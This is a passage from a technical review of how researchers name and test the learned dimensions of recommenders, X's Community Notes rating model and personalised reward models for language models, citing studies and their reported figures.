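The three studies used different methods, but in all of them the factors captured horror very well and crime badly. The studies are not independent, because they all used MovieLens data. A simple explanation for the pattern is that a recommender can learn a genre only to the extent that the genre has its own audience. Many people watch a lot of horror and many others avoid it, whereas crime films probably appeal to viewers who have little else in common.

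Genres are convenient because most film datasets include them, but tags written by viewers allow a wider range of names. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) used such tags in *From Knots to Knobs* and measured how concentrated each tag's activity was among a dictionary's 8,192 features. "Quentin Tarantino" was among the most concentrated tags in all three models they examined, and "James Bond" and "Coen brothers" were among them in two. The least concentrated tag was "boring" in two models and "BD-R", a type of disc, in the third.

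### Genre, release date and popularity

Some of the best-matched features do not correspond to anything a viewer is likely to care about. In every recommender and dataset they tried, Arviv and colleagues found a feature that was active for popular items. The top 50 films for this feature were, on average, among the most popular 6% in the matrix factorization and the most popular 4% in the neural network. Other features, such as "1990s action" and "Golden-Age" films, tracked release dates.

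A feature that corresponds to films from one decade might reflect a taste for that decade's style of filmmaking, the age of the viewers, or which films were on television when they were young. People can only rate films they have come across, so a recommender's features reflect exposure as well as taste.

Popularity could also explain features with other names. If most of the family films in a dataset were heavily advertised, a feature named "family films" could track how many people had seen a film. Koren and colleagues' separate term for each film does not rule this out, because it covers how highly people rate a film on average, not how many people rate it. A fair test would compare family films with other films that just as many people had seen.

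Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, searched directly for features linked to popularity. They invented 409,600 users, each with a history of 50 items drawn at random from either the most or the least popular tenth of the catalogue, and looked for the features whose average activity differed most between the two groups. In datasets of films, beers and restaurants, the ten real users with the most activity on the feature most strongly linked to popularity had chosen a larger share of popular items than the typical user.

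The invented histories were meant to isolate popularity from other influences. But popular films also tend to differ from obscure ones in budget, language and age. Drawing films at random from each group preserves these differences, so the features could track any of them.

### What happens when someone changes a feature

A feature that only happened to correlate with popularity might have no effect on the recommendations, so Ahmadov and Mansoury tested what happened when they changed the features. They turned down those linked to popular items, turned up those linked to unpopular ones, and measured the share of the catalogue that then appeared in at least five people's recommendations. For comparison, they made changes of the same size to randomly chosen features. For films, at a middling threshold for choosing features, this share was 57% with the targeted changes and 48% with the random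 ones. For restaurants, the advantage was smaller, and it disappeared at the strictest threshold (34.1% with targeted changes and 34.5% with random ones).

This comparison matters because almost any disturbance will change some recommendations. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, report no such control. They trained an autoencoder with 50 features on a recommender for Amazon's fashion products, and a language model linked six of the features to women's fashion. Increasing these six by half raised the share of women's products in 50 customers' recommendations from 53% to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%. With 50 recommendations per customer, one percentage point is about 25 items out of 2,500. The changes were in the expected direction, and halving the features particularly reduced recommendations of bras and lingerie. But the six features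 had little effect on the overall balance, and it is unclear whether six others would have had less.

Spišák and colleagues obtained more visible effects by mixing a person's active features with a chosen one. For one user, who had watched 33 films, the original recommendations centred on classic Hollywood films, musicals and film noir. Giving a "love story" feature a weight of 15% added *Titanic*, as well as two films that suited the user's existing tastes, *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*. In tests on many users of this recommender, a mild change produced more films with the chosen tag while keeping the recommendations relevant.

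The same procedure worked less well on another recommender. Spišák and colleagues chose a feature for each tag in two ways, taking either the feature that best represented the tag or the one most unique to it. Representative features worked better than unique ones in the first recommender but had no useful effect in the second, because many tags shared the same feature. Unique features worked somewhat better there, though still less well than in the first recommender. Yet by one of their measures, the second recommender had the closest match between tags and features. How well a feature matches a tag is therefore a poor guide to whether changing the feature will have the effect the tag describes.

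Even successful steering meets only part of the causation test, which requires that changing the named *quality* changes the score. Arviv and colleagues increased a feature in Bob Dylan's embedding until he appeared among the top 30 recommendations for people who mainly listened to metal, contemporary pop or electronic music. This shows that the feature affects the recommendations, but Dylan's songs hadn't changed, and the experiment gives no reason to think that metal fans would enjoy them. Similarly, in the restaurant guide example, editing the café's position on the "white tablecloths" axis without buying any tablecloths would raise its predicted rating whether or not diners care about them.

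### Whether a label explains a taste

A feature that matches the horror label shows that horror films have overlapping audiences. People in those audiences might enjoy being frightened, like low-budget films, or want something to watch with friends. Each of these reasons would produce much the same feature, so the label describes the films but doesn't explain why people like them.

The data often do not record whether people liked the films. Castells and Jannach point out that buying an item does not necessarily mean liking it. Arviv and colleagues, in their film experiment, counted every rated film as a positive choice, so a one-star rating of *The Exorcist* counted the same as a five-star rating. Alfasi and colleagues treated Amazon ratings similarly. Features learned from such data describe what people choose to watch or buy, which is related to what they like but also depends on price,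 advertising and what a website shows them. Spišák and colleagues counted only film ratings of 4 or more, which is a closer measure of liking.

The tag "boring" expresses a viewer's reaction, whereas "James Bond" describes a film's content. The activity for "boring" was spread over many features, perhaps because people disagree about which films are boring. A recommender might still represent well what each viewer finds boring, but a single label per film could not reveal this.

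To test whether a method recovers people's reasons, researchers need to know those reasons in advance. Datta and colleagues did this with simulated users, whose ratings depended only on randomly selected facts about the films. They factorized these ratings, built a shadow model, and scored how well its explanations matched the true preferences, where 1 was a perfect match. They also scored the explanations against partly or fully randomized preferences.

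With three types of user and three factors, the average score was 0.75 for the true preferences, 0.51 for partly random ones and 0 for fully random ones. With ten types of user and 15 factors, the scores were 0.22, 0.19 and 0. The explanations still contained some information about what the simulated users wanted, but they scored almost as high for partly random preferences as for the true ones. Real people's reasons are surely more varied than those of ten types of simulated user.

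When Datta and colleagues instead built the factors by hand from the true preferences, the explanations recovered those preferences perfectly. This suggests that much of the loss occurred when the recommender learned its factors, before anyone tried to interpret them. Even a perfect explanation of learned factors would describe only what the recommender had learned, which may differ from the true preferences.

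### Stability and coverage

Selke and Balke ran each factorization at least three times from different random starts. After they used the SVD to choose the axes, the results did not differ significantly. The refitted models of Gabbolini and colleagues differed much more. This may be partly because Selke and Balke had removed every film with fewer than 20 ratings, and unpopular items have the least stable vectors. We may therefore learn little about the rest of the catalogue from a stable set of axes for well-known films.

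The two recommenders built by Arviv and colleagues provide an indirect test of whether sparse features recur across models. Both produced features named "horror", "children's" and "1990s action". Only the matrix factorization had features for action in general and for adventure, and only the neural network had one for 1980s comedies. This comparison is stricter than an ordinary refit because the type of model also changed, but it is looser in that two features can share a name while being active for rather different films. This is less of a concern for the horror features than for most, because nearly all of their top 50 films are labelled horror in both models.

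Coverage is harder to judge from the published figures. In one recommender that Spišák and colleagues studied, 32 active features per person preserved 95% of the original model's success at finding films that people later chose. Klenitskiy and colleagues also lost very little accuracy with about 100 active features at a time. But these figures include features without a convincing name. In a model with 8,192 features, only 834 were the most specific match for at least one tag.

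Some names are also too broad to count as interpretations. In the study by Alfasi and colleagues, most of the first 22 of the 50 features received labels as broad as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which fits nearly everything in a fashion catalogue. One could measure coverage directly by switching off every feature without a specific name and counting how many of the original recommendations remained.

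## Community Notes: a named axis that decides what is published

The basic model behind Community Notes is a matrix factorization with a single axis, which researchers usually read as political left and right. A note needs support from both sides of that axis to appear under a post. X says that enough contributors "from different points of view" must rate the note helpful. Contributors don't tell X their politics, so a point of view here is just a position on the learned axis. A film recommender works equally well whether or not anyone names its factors, but the meaning of the Community Notes axis matters because it determines whose support a note needs. Other companies have adopted the rule too. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a page about the equivalent feature on Meta's platforms, people who disagreed about earlier notes must agree that a new one is helpful.

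### The rating model

Twitter, now X, began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and the model predicts how rater u will rate note n:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and the rater's intercept i_u measures how lenient that rater is. The rater's factor f_u and the note's factor f_n are single numbers. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note's intercept i_n measures how helpful people find the note after the model accounts for their leniency and viewpoints.

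Community Notes gives each note one score for everybody, its intercept i_n, whereas a recommender would use the whole sum to show each person the notes that person would like. Under the 2022 rules, a note appeared publicly if its intercept was at least 0.40, counted as unhelpful at −0.08 or below, and otherwise waited for more ratings.

The penalties used in training keep a note that only one side likes from getting a high intercept. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each factor, so the fit attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible. Suppose μ is 0.5 and all raters are equally lenient, with viewpoints of either 1 or −1. If many raters at 1 call a note helpful and nobody at −1 rates it, the note's intercept and factor have to add up to about 0.5. The combination with the smallest penalty is an intercept of 0.08 and a factor of 0.42,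 so the note stays hidden. If just as many raters at −1 also call it helpful, any factor other than zero would raise one group's predictions and lower the other's. The intercept then has to rise to about 0.5, and the note appears.

Wojcik and colleagues also asked Twitter users outside the programme whether they found the selected notes helpful. In April 2022, nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans did. An earlier survey had included notes chosen by simpler methods, such as requiring 84% of a note's ratings to be favourable. Compared with these, the notes chosen by matrix factorization did about 3 percentage points better among Democrats and 10 points better among Republicans. Allowing for viewpoint therefore helped most among Republicans, but a large gap between the parties remained.

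### Reading ideology from votes and follows

Ideal-point models in political science work from similar data. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal published one in 1985 that uses only legislators' recorded (roll-call) votes. According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), a single left-right dimension explains most of the variation in such votes, though some legislatures and periods need a second.

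Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks showed in 2014 that when parties are strongly polarised, one dimension can fit the votes well even if legislators disagree about more than one thing. If every vote on taxes, abortion and defence splits along party lines, the votes don't show which members privately side with the other party on abortion.

Contributors to Community Notes are pseudonymous, so the scale can't be checked against their party labels, as it can for legislators, and a check has to use other evidence. One source is the politicians people follow on social media, since someone who follows several socialist members of parliament is probably on the left. *Your most telling friends* (2021) applied this idea to the French parliament and found two interpretable axes. The first matched the parties' left-right economic positions and the second their attitudes to European integration, both as rated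 by experts in a 2019 survey.

### An outside check in 13 countries

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) tested what the Community Notes axis means. They refitted X's model to 133 million ratings and estimated the political positions of accounts in 13 countries from the members of parliament they followed. Raters tend to favor notes that correct their political opponents, so if the axis is political, notes on left-wing posts should have factors of one sign and notes on right-wing posts the other.

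In the United States, this held for 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members. For accounts in general, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took pairs of notes whose factors had opposite signs and measured how often the political positions of the posts' authors put the two notes in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. Left-right position scored 0.822 in the United States. When they used the strongest divide in each country's pattern of follows, the average score across the 13 countries was 0.808, ranging from 0.729 in Israel to 0.850 in Poland.

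This is a fairly demanding prediction test, because the political scale came from whom accounts follow and the note factors came from ratings. It is also stricter than naming a feature after the films that activate it most. But the test covers only accounts that follow at least three members of parliament, whose owners are presumably more political than most. It also leaves out deleted posts, and authors had deleted a third of the posts with published notes, compared with 15% of the others.

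The 13-country result best supports the name "the country's main political divide". That divide usually resembles left and right, but in Japan and Brazil the direction that best separated the notes also reflected attitudes to elites and institutions.

An axis that captures a country's main divide also keeps many corrections about that divide hidden, because raters on the two sides don't agree on them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks:

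| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation were published. These figures can't rule out that some election notes were worse. Poor quality is a less likely explanation in a case from the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false rumour that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. Users wrote fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared, because raters couldn't agree on facts that anyone could verify. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran simulations in which they knew which notes were helpful, and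 found that the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of the helpful ones.

### A second axis of disagreement

Wojcik and colleagues used one axis because adding a second lowered the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. They had just 3,261 raters with enough ratings to use, and expected to add axes as the programme grew. X has since added several models for different topics and groups of raters, but each still has one axis.

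Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model with two axes to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters. They compared errors on held-out ratings to find out how many axes the data support. X had by then replaced the original file, so they ran the full comparison on a later release with 55.7 million ratings.

| Number of axes | Typical error on held-out ratings |
|---|---|
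| 0 (intercepts only) | 0.3771 |
| 1 | 0.3085 |
| 2 | 0.2899 |
| 3 | 0.2892 |

The first axis removes about a third of the squared error that the intercepts leave. The second raises this to 41%, and the third adds less than one percentage point. The second axis also reduced the error in each of five random splits of the ratings. On the original file, where Andreou and Sirivianos had already compared up to two axes, the second axis reduced the error from 0.2936 to 0.2784.

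The second axis accounts for 42.6% of the variance in the notes' factors, which makes it look even more important than the previous measure did, but a control experiment showed that this figure means little. A model with two axes will use both, even when there is nothing for the second to describe. Andreou and Sirivianos kept the same pairs of raters and notes but shuffled the ratings among them, which destroyed any real pattern. The refitted model still divided the variance evenly between its two axes, even though they predicted held-out ratings no better than the intercepts alone.

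Andreou and Sirivianos named the axes by choosing a rotation with the SVD and then looking at where notes on ten topics fell. Notes on immigration, elections and climate lay furthest from zero on the first axis, which they interpreted as left versus right. On the second axis, notes about COVID and Ukraine were furthest from zero on average, while notes about immigration and cryptocurrency were near zero. They concluded that this axis reflects trust in institutions such as public health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. This method is much like naming film axes by eye. The ten topics cover only 21% of the notes, which were selected using mostly English keywords.

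A second axis could improve predictions without reflecting a general viewpoint, for example by capturing only who likes notes about vaccines. Andreou and Sirivianos tested this by removing all COVID and Ukraine notes and learning the raters' positions from the other eight topics. They then fixed those positions, used half of the ratings on each removed topic to place its notes, and predicted the other half.

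| Topic left out | Intercepts only | One axis | Two axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

The second axis reduced the error more than the first did on both topics. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the raters' positions on it, the improvement disappeared. So people's ratings of notes on subjects such as guns and climate help predict how they will rate notes about vaccines, in a way that a single axis does not capture.

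This is good evidence for a second axis, but it doesn't show that the axis is institutional trust. In the transfer test, the first axis correlated at 0.63 with the main model's left-right axis. The second correlated at −0.26 with the left-right axis and 0.26 with the supposed trust axis, so its relationship to each was equally weak.

The transfer model's two axes were nearly equal in size, which makes their rotation unreliable, but rotation alone can't explain correlations this low. If the main model's two axes are uncorrelated, they together account for only about 14% of the variation in the transfer model's second axis (0.26² + 0.26²). They would account for all of it if the axes had only rotated within the same plane. Noise may explain some of the difference, since the transfer model used far fewer ratings, but the axis that predicted the COVID ratings could also partly reflect something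 the main model's two axes don't capture.

Andreou and Sirivianos mention several other possible interpretations of the second axis. Among active raters, position on this axis correlates at −0.23 with leniency and at 0.26 with the square of the left-right position, which is large for people at either extreme. The axis could therefore partly separate strict raters from lenient ones, or moderates from partisans. Some of its variation may also be regional, because the groups to which X assigns raters by region, country or language account for 7.1% of it. Giving some of the raters a questionnaire on trust in institutions would test the axis's name much more directly.

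X is less likely to publish notes that strongly divide raters on the second axis. Andreou and Sirivianos selected notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters on the first axis, then sorted them into fifths by how strongly they divided raters on the second. X had published 71.5% of the least divisive fifth and 11.7% of the most divisive. The difference isn't simply a result of using one axis, because the most divisive notes also have low intercepts in the two-axis model and wouldn't be published with that model under the present rule.

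But the two-axis model does record that people at one end of the second axis find these notes helpful, whereas in the one-axis model the notes appear only as weakly divisive, with less general appeal. X could use this information to publish fewer notes, by requiring agreement across both axes, or to publish more, by accepting agreement across either.

### Which raters count as neutral

A rater whose factor is zero is neutral in the model, because the product f_u·f_n is then zero for every note and the rater ranks notes only by their intercepts. "Helpfulness across viewpoints" is therefore the opinion of a hypothetical rater at zero, and it matters a lot what views that rater would hold.

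Gamba and colleagues show that the ratings can't answer this. They call the intercept the note's quality, q, and write v for the note's ideological lean and u for the reviewer's ideology. Leaving leniency aside, the rating is q + uv. Now choose any number γ, subtract it from every reviewer's ideology, and add γv to every note's quality:

(q + γv) + (u − γ)v = q + uv

No rating changes. A rotation leaves the intercepts alone, but this shift changes the very number that decides publication.

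In their example, note A has a quality of 0.8 and leans left (v = −1), while note B has a quality of 0.6 and leans right (v = 1). Three reviewers rate them:

| Reviewer's ideology | Ideology after a shift of 1 | Rating of note A | Rating of note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.2 | 2.6 |

With γ = 1, note A's quality becomes 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and note B's becomes 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. The second reviewer's rating of A is still −0.2 + (−1 × −1) = 0.8, but this reviewer now counts as left-wing instead of neutral, and B has replaced A as the better note. More reviewers wouldn't help, because the shift would preserve their ratings too. Gamba and colleagues prove that for any two notes with different leans, some shift reverses their order, so no method that uses only ratings can guarantee the right ranking.

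In practice, the size penalties determine the shift. The penalty on the reviewers' ideologies is smallest when their average is zero, so it pulls the neutral point towards the average reviewer. The penalty on the notes' qualities counteracts this, because adding the leans to the qualities usually makes the squared qualities larger. If quality and lean are unrelated, the fitted neutral point lies between the true one and the average reviewer. The average ideology in the example is 0.5, and equal penalties put neutral at about 0.26. Note A then gets 0.54 and note B gets 0.86, so the worse note scores higher. Any shift above 0.10 would reverse their order.

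A heavier penalty on quality keeps the neutral point closer to its true position. In simulations where the average reviewer was at 2, Gamba and colleagues raised the ratio of the quality penalty to the ideology penalty from 0.1 to 10, and the estimated shift fell from 1.69 to 0.04. But too heavy a penalty shrinks every quality score towards zero and can make the scores uninformative. Wojcik and colleagues set their intercept penalty at five times the factor penalty so that notes would need broad support, which also affects whose opinion counts as neutral.

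The model ranks notes correctly if the average reviewer is neutral and quality is unrelated to lean. In simulations that met these conditions, the total quality of its top ten notes fell less than 1% short of the best possible ten. When the average reviewer was two standard deviations from neutral, the shortfall was 21%. If left-leaning notes were better sourced than right-leaning ones, or the reverse, the second condition would fail and the neutral point could move even with a balanced pool of reviewers.

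Outsiders can't easily check whether the average contributor is politically neutral, because contributors volunteer and X publishes nothing about their politics. Filtering can also shift the average, and the 2022 system's filters removed about half of the raters. In the 2022 survey, Democrats liked the selected notes more than Republicans did, as would be expected if the pool leaned left. But the gap could also arise because many Republicans distrust fact-checkers in general.

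The 13-country check can't settle the matter either. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti predicted the signs of the notes' factors, but Gamba and colleagues' shift changes only the reviewers' ideologies and the notes' qualities, so the check's scores would be the same for every γ. The evidence can therefore support a name for an axis's direction even if the axis's neutral point is arbitrary.

If experts labelled some of the notes, their judgments would fix the neutral point, though at the experts' own perspective. X could also measure a sign of quality directly, such as whether a note cites sources, or require high predicted ratings from people on both sides of neutral. Under that last rule, only notes with high quality and little lean would pass. A shift in the neutral point changes a note's quality by γv, so it would barely affect these notes.

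Gamba and colleagues also point out that ranking notes from the average reviewer's perspective isn't necessarily wrong. It favours the notes that reviewers like most on average, which may be a reasonable aim if the reviewers represent the public, but is different from finding the most accurate notes.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) addresses a separate weakness, which is that the model gives careful and careless raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. The paper adds a quality parameter for each rater so that the system needs fewer ratings and is harder to manipulate.

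### "Left" and "right" in different countries

*Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that an axis named "left/right" reflects similar beliefs everywhere. It combines 1,299 questions from existing surveys and places 1.14 million people on up to four scales: social liberalism, economic left and right, commitment to democracy, and hostility to elites.

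In the United States, social conservatives tend to be on the economic right. The correlation between the social and economic scales is 0.70, the highest among the 83 countries where Ibrahim and colleagues could measure it. The median was −0.015, so in a typical country someone's social views barely help predict their economic views. In Austria the correlation was −0.47, so social conservatives there tend to be on the economic left.

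The words "left" and "right" also vary in meaning between countries. People who place themselves on the right are usually more socially conservative in the United States and France, with correlations of about 0.5. In Slovakia and Czechia the relationship is weakly reversed, at about −0.2, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that "left" is still associated with the communist past there. Of the 81 countries with data on all four scales, 39 were most divided over democracy or elites, which a left-right scale would not capture.

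The figures for individual countries are less certain than the overall pattern, because many countries had only one question about economic redistribution and the social questions worked slightly differently across regions. But correcting for measurement error moved the median correlation only to −0.021, so noise in the answers doesn't explain why it is close to zero.

The 13 countries Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested include the United States, Canada, Germany and Australia, where social and economic views line up unusually well. "Left/right" may fit less well in the many countries they didn't test. Because they compared the axis with each country's own main divide, high scores in Poland and the United States don't show that the axis reflects the same beliefs in both.

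The ratings connect countries only through people who rate notes from more than one of them. If two countries had no raters or notes in common, reversing the sign of every rater and note factor in one of them would not change any prediction. So positive factors on a Polish note and an American note may not mean that the same kind of person finds both helpful.

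## Splitting a reward model into components and users

Community Notes records who gave each rating, so it can estimate a viewpoint for every rater. An ordinary reward model has a single head for everyone, so if some people like jokes in an answer and others dislike them, the head can reflect only the balance of their preferences. Researchers have tried to recover the separate preferences by looking for several directions in the pooled comparisons or by fitting weights for each user.

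### Principal components as reward heads

Luo and colleagues took the first approach in their method, Decomposed Reward Models. They ran about 550,000 pairs of answers, some judged by people and others by GPT models, through two existing reward models built on the language models Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. They then used the first 50 principal components of the vectors from rejected to chosen answers, together with their negatives, as 100 reward heads.

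People's choices have little direct influence on these components. If someone had preferred the other answer, the arrow (2, 1) would have become (−2, −1), which lies along the same line and adds just as much variation in every direction. The choices affect only the average arrow, which the method subtracts before it computes the components. A component therefore describes a common way that two answers to the same prompt differ, whether or not anyone cares about the difference.

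Luo and colleagues offer an approximate calculation to link the components to preferences. According to this calculation, the best reward head w satisfies

Σw = (2λ/c)w

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the arrows, λ is the strength of a penalty on the length of w, and c is a constant that comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. Principal components satisfy an equation of this form, in which the number in front of w is the variance along the component. But the paper doesn't give the value of c, which works out at −1/4. The variance would then have to be negative, so the only solution is w = 0. This is because the calculation assumes that the average arrow is zero, in which case no head fits the choices better than one that gives every answer the same score. The components may still be useful, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

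In the main experiment, Luo and colleagues tested the heads on five categories of comparison, each with just over 80 pairs. With Gemma 2B, an ordinary single head trained on the same data was right on 69.0% of the humour pairs, while the best of the 100 heads was right on 96.4%.

The best of many heads will score well partly by luck. On 80 pairs, a head with random outputs would average 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/80), or 5.6 percentage points. The best of 100 such heads would typically score 64%, about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and would reach 69% only about one time in twenty. So this kind of luck can't explain a score of 96.4%.

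Guessing is too weak a comparison, though, because the humour pairs probably all differ in a similar way, with one funny answer and one more serious one. If all 80 arrows pointed in the same direction, almost any head or its negative would get every pair right. A high score for the best head may therefore show only that the pairs in a category are similar.

Random directions make a better control. Luo and colleagues generated random heads and combined them in the same way as the components, using five labelled pairs from each category. They weighted each head in proportion to e^(−loss), where the loss measures how badly the head fits the five pairs. The table shows the results for Gemma 2B, using the better of two kinds of random head.

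| Category | Single trained head | Best single component | Random heads combined | Components combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 71.3% | 78.9% |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 78.2% | 87.1% |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 90.7% | 97.5% |

On humour, random heads achieved about three quarters of the combined components' improvement over the single head. On scientific rigour, they did as well as the components. Across all five categories, the components scored 90.0% and the random heads 84.8%. With Llama 3 8B, the single head scored 84.4%, the better random heads 87.5% and the components 93.1%. The components contain useful information that random directions lack, but much of the gain comes from having many directions and a few labelled examples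 for choosing among them. On safety questions from another benchmark, with both models, one kind of random head did slightly better than the components.

These scores don't establish what any component means. With Gemma 2B, head 9 was the best for humour and tied for the best on user-friendliness, and head 12 was the best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Someone could name head 9 after either of its two categories, or after a third quality that funny and user-friendly answers share. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine each head to see what it represents. They also picked the best heads using the same pairs that supplied the scores, so the names haven't yet been tested by using them to make predictions about new answers.

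### Shared directions with weights for each user

Pooled comparisons can't show which preferences belong to the same person, so *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) also uses the identity of each user. In its method, PReF, a network gives every answer several base scores. A user's reward for an answer is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by that user's weight for it, as in a matrix factorization.

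PReF starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. An SVD of this table gives initial estimates of the user weights and base scores, and further training improves their fit to the users' choices. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training from a random start gave much less consistent results. They also note that any invertible change of axes fits equally well, and they penalise large user weights.

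For a new user, PReF keeps the base scores fixed and estimates only the weights. It shows the user pairs of answers for which their preference is least certain, given their earlier choices. With this strategy, 15 comparisons worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

To interpret the base scores, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the scores' principal components, collected the answers at the top and bottom of each component, and asked GPT-4 what distinguished the two groups. They tried this on 84 users simulated by GPT-4o. Each user had two preferences, such as for concise and formal answers, drawn from seven pairs of opposites. The names GPT-4 suggested for the components included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which match two of the seven pairs.

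This is better evidence than naming film axes by eye, because the researchers knew what the users wanted. But the method recovered only some of the planted qualities. GPT-4o had also written the answers to display those qualities, which probably made them easier to find than in ordinary text. Nobody checked whether the names predicted where new answers would fall.

The results on real preferences are harder to interpret. PReF needs several people to judge the same pair of responses. PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on their conversations with language models, has no such shared pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to simulate the participants' judgments, based on what the participants had written about themselves. The resulting preferences may reflect GPT-4o's assumptions about what, say, a religious pensioner would like.

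They also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. After 15 comparisons, PReF chose personalised revisions of GPT-4o's answers, and the volunteers preferred these to the originals 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This shows that people liked the revisions, but not that different people needed different ones. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering, and may have had similar tastes. Showing each volunteer some answers personalised for another would have tested whether the personalisation mattered.

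Bose and colleagues offer less help with interpretation. Their method, LoRe, represents each user as a weighted mixture of shared reward directions, so the weights can show which users resemble each other. But they describe the directions as latent and don't name them. They support the method with its predictive accuracy, reporting 71.0% on PRISM with only about four training examples per user, compared with 62.5% for a single model shared by everyone.

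### A formatting error that looked like a preference

Eldagla and colleagues found an error in LoRe's published code, which stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a Python list. As a result, only the rejected answers had brackets and quotation marks around them, and the reward model could predict choices from this formatting alone.

With the error, LoRe predicted about 98% of held-out choices correctly. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model that LoRe was meant to improve. They report, citing private correspondence with the LoRe team, that the error also affected the published accuracies.

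The error also made the shared directions meaningless as descriptions of preferences, because they all converged on the direction that detected the formatting. Each user's weights sum to 1, so any mixture of identical directions is that same direction, and users with quite different weights had the same reward.

Testing on held-out data did not reveal the problem, because the held-out answers had the same brackets. The direction would probably have passed a stability test too, since every refit would have found the same formatting. Reading the answers at the two ends of the axis, as GPT-4 did for PReF, would probably have exposed the brackets at once. This is a good reason to interpret a reward direction even when its predictions look excellent.

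There was a second mistake. The code was supposed to keep the shared directions close to the original reward head, but instead of that head it loaded a column of numbers from an internal layer of the network. Eldagla and colleagues corrected both mistakes before comparing LoRe with their own method.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports a separate comparison of personalised reward models, averaged over 20 random divisions of the users. On PRISM, LoRe scored 63.0% and a single shared model 64.4%. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 100 training comparisons for each of 20 people, LoRe scored 68.3% and the shared model 67.8%. The paper's own method, which learns starting weights that it can quickly adapt to each user, scored 64.9% on PRISM with the same type of embedding and 65.3% with a newer one. Any benefit from learning real users' individual preferences with these models is small so far.

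### Separating the population from the individual

Even an accurate personalised model doesn't show how much its accuracy owes to differences between users. To find out, Eldagla and colleagues use their division of each user's weights into a population part w̄ and a per-user part δ:

r = e(x, y)·V(w̄ + δ)

V contains the shared reward directions and w̄ contains the population weights, so Vw̄ is the population direction. Suppose there are two shared directions, w̄ = (1, 0.5), and one user's deviation from w̄ is δ = (−1.5, 0). The user's weights are then w̄ + δ = (−0.5, 0.5), so the user dislikes answers that score highly on the first direction, though most people like them.

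The choices alone don't determine this division, because adding a vector to w̄ and subtracting it from every user's δ changes no prediction, much as shifting the neutral point leaves Community Notes ratings unchanged. The size penalties determine the division. In their main settings, Eldagla and colleagues penalised the per-user terms 1,000 times as strongly as the population direction. At the best fit, the average per-user term is then a thousandth of the population direction, so the population direction is almost exactly the average of all the users' directions.

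Setting every per-user term δ to zero after training gives a model that treats all users alike. If these terms describe real differences in taste, its predictions should be worse than the full model's.

Eldagla and colleagues ran this test on Community Alignment, a dataset of choices from about 15,000 people in five countries. They selected 200 users who had made comparisons in English, typically 225 each. The new method correctly predicted 67% of these users' held-out choices, compared with 64% for Skywork, the existing reward model, and 61% for LoRe. LoRe correctly predicted 99.5% of its training comparisons, so it had mostly memorised them.

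All of the new method's advantage came from the population direction. Removing the per-user terms changed the method's accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. Eldagla and colleagues suspected that their penalty might be suppressing the per-user terms, but the terms didn't help at any of nine penalty strengths, including zero. They also didn't help for users with at least 200 or 250 comparisons.

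Eldagla and colleagues also tested the per-user terms on an easier task. They learned the shared directions and population weights from 140 users, kept them fixed, and fitted only a δ for each of 60 new users.

| Comparisons from each new user | Population direction alone | With a fitted per-user term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

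The existing reward model scored 63.8% for these users, so the population direction was useful even for people it was not fitted to. Fitting a per-user term made the predictions slightly worse, particularly with few comparisons, when the term mostly fitted noise.

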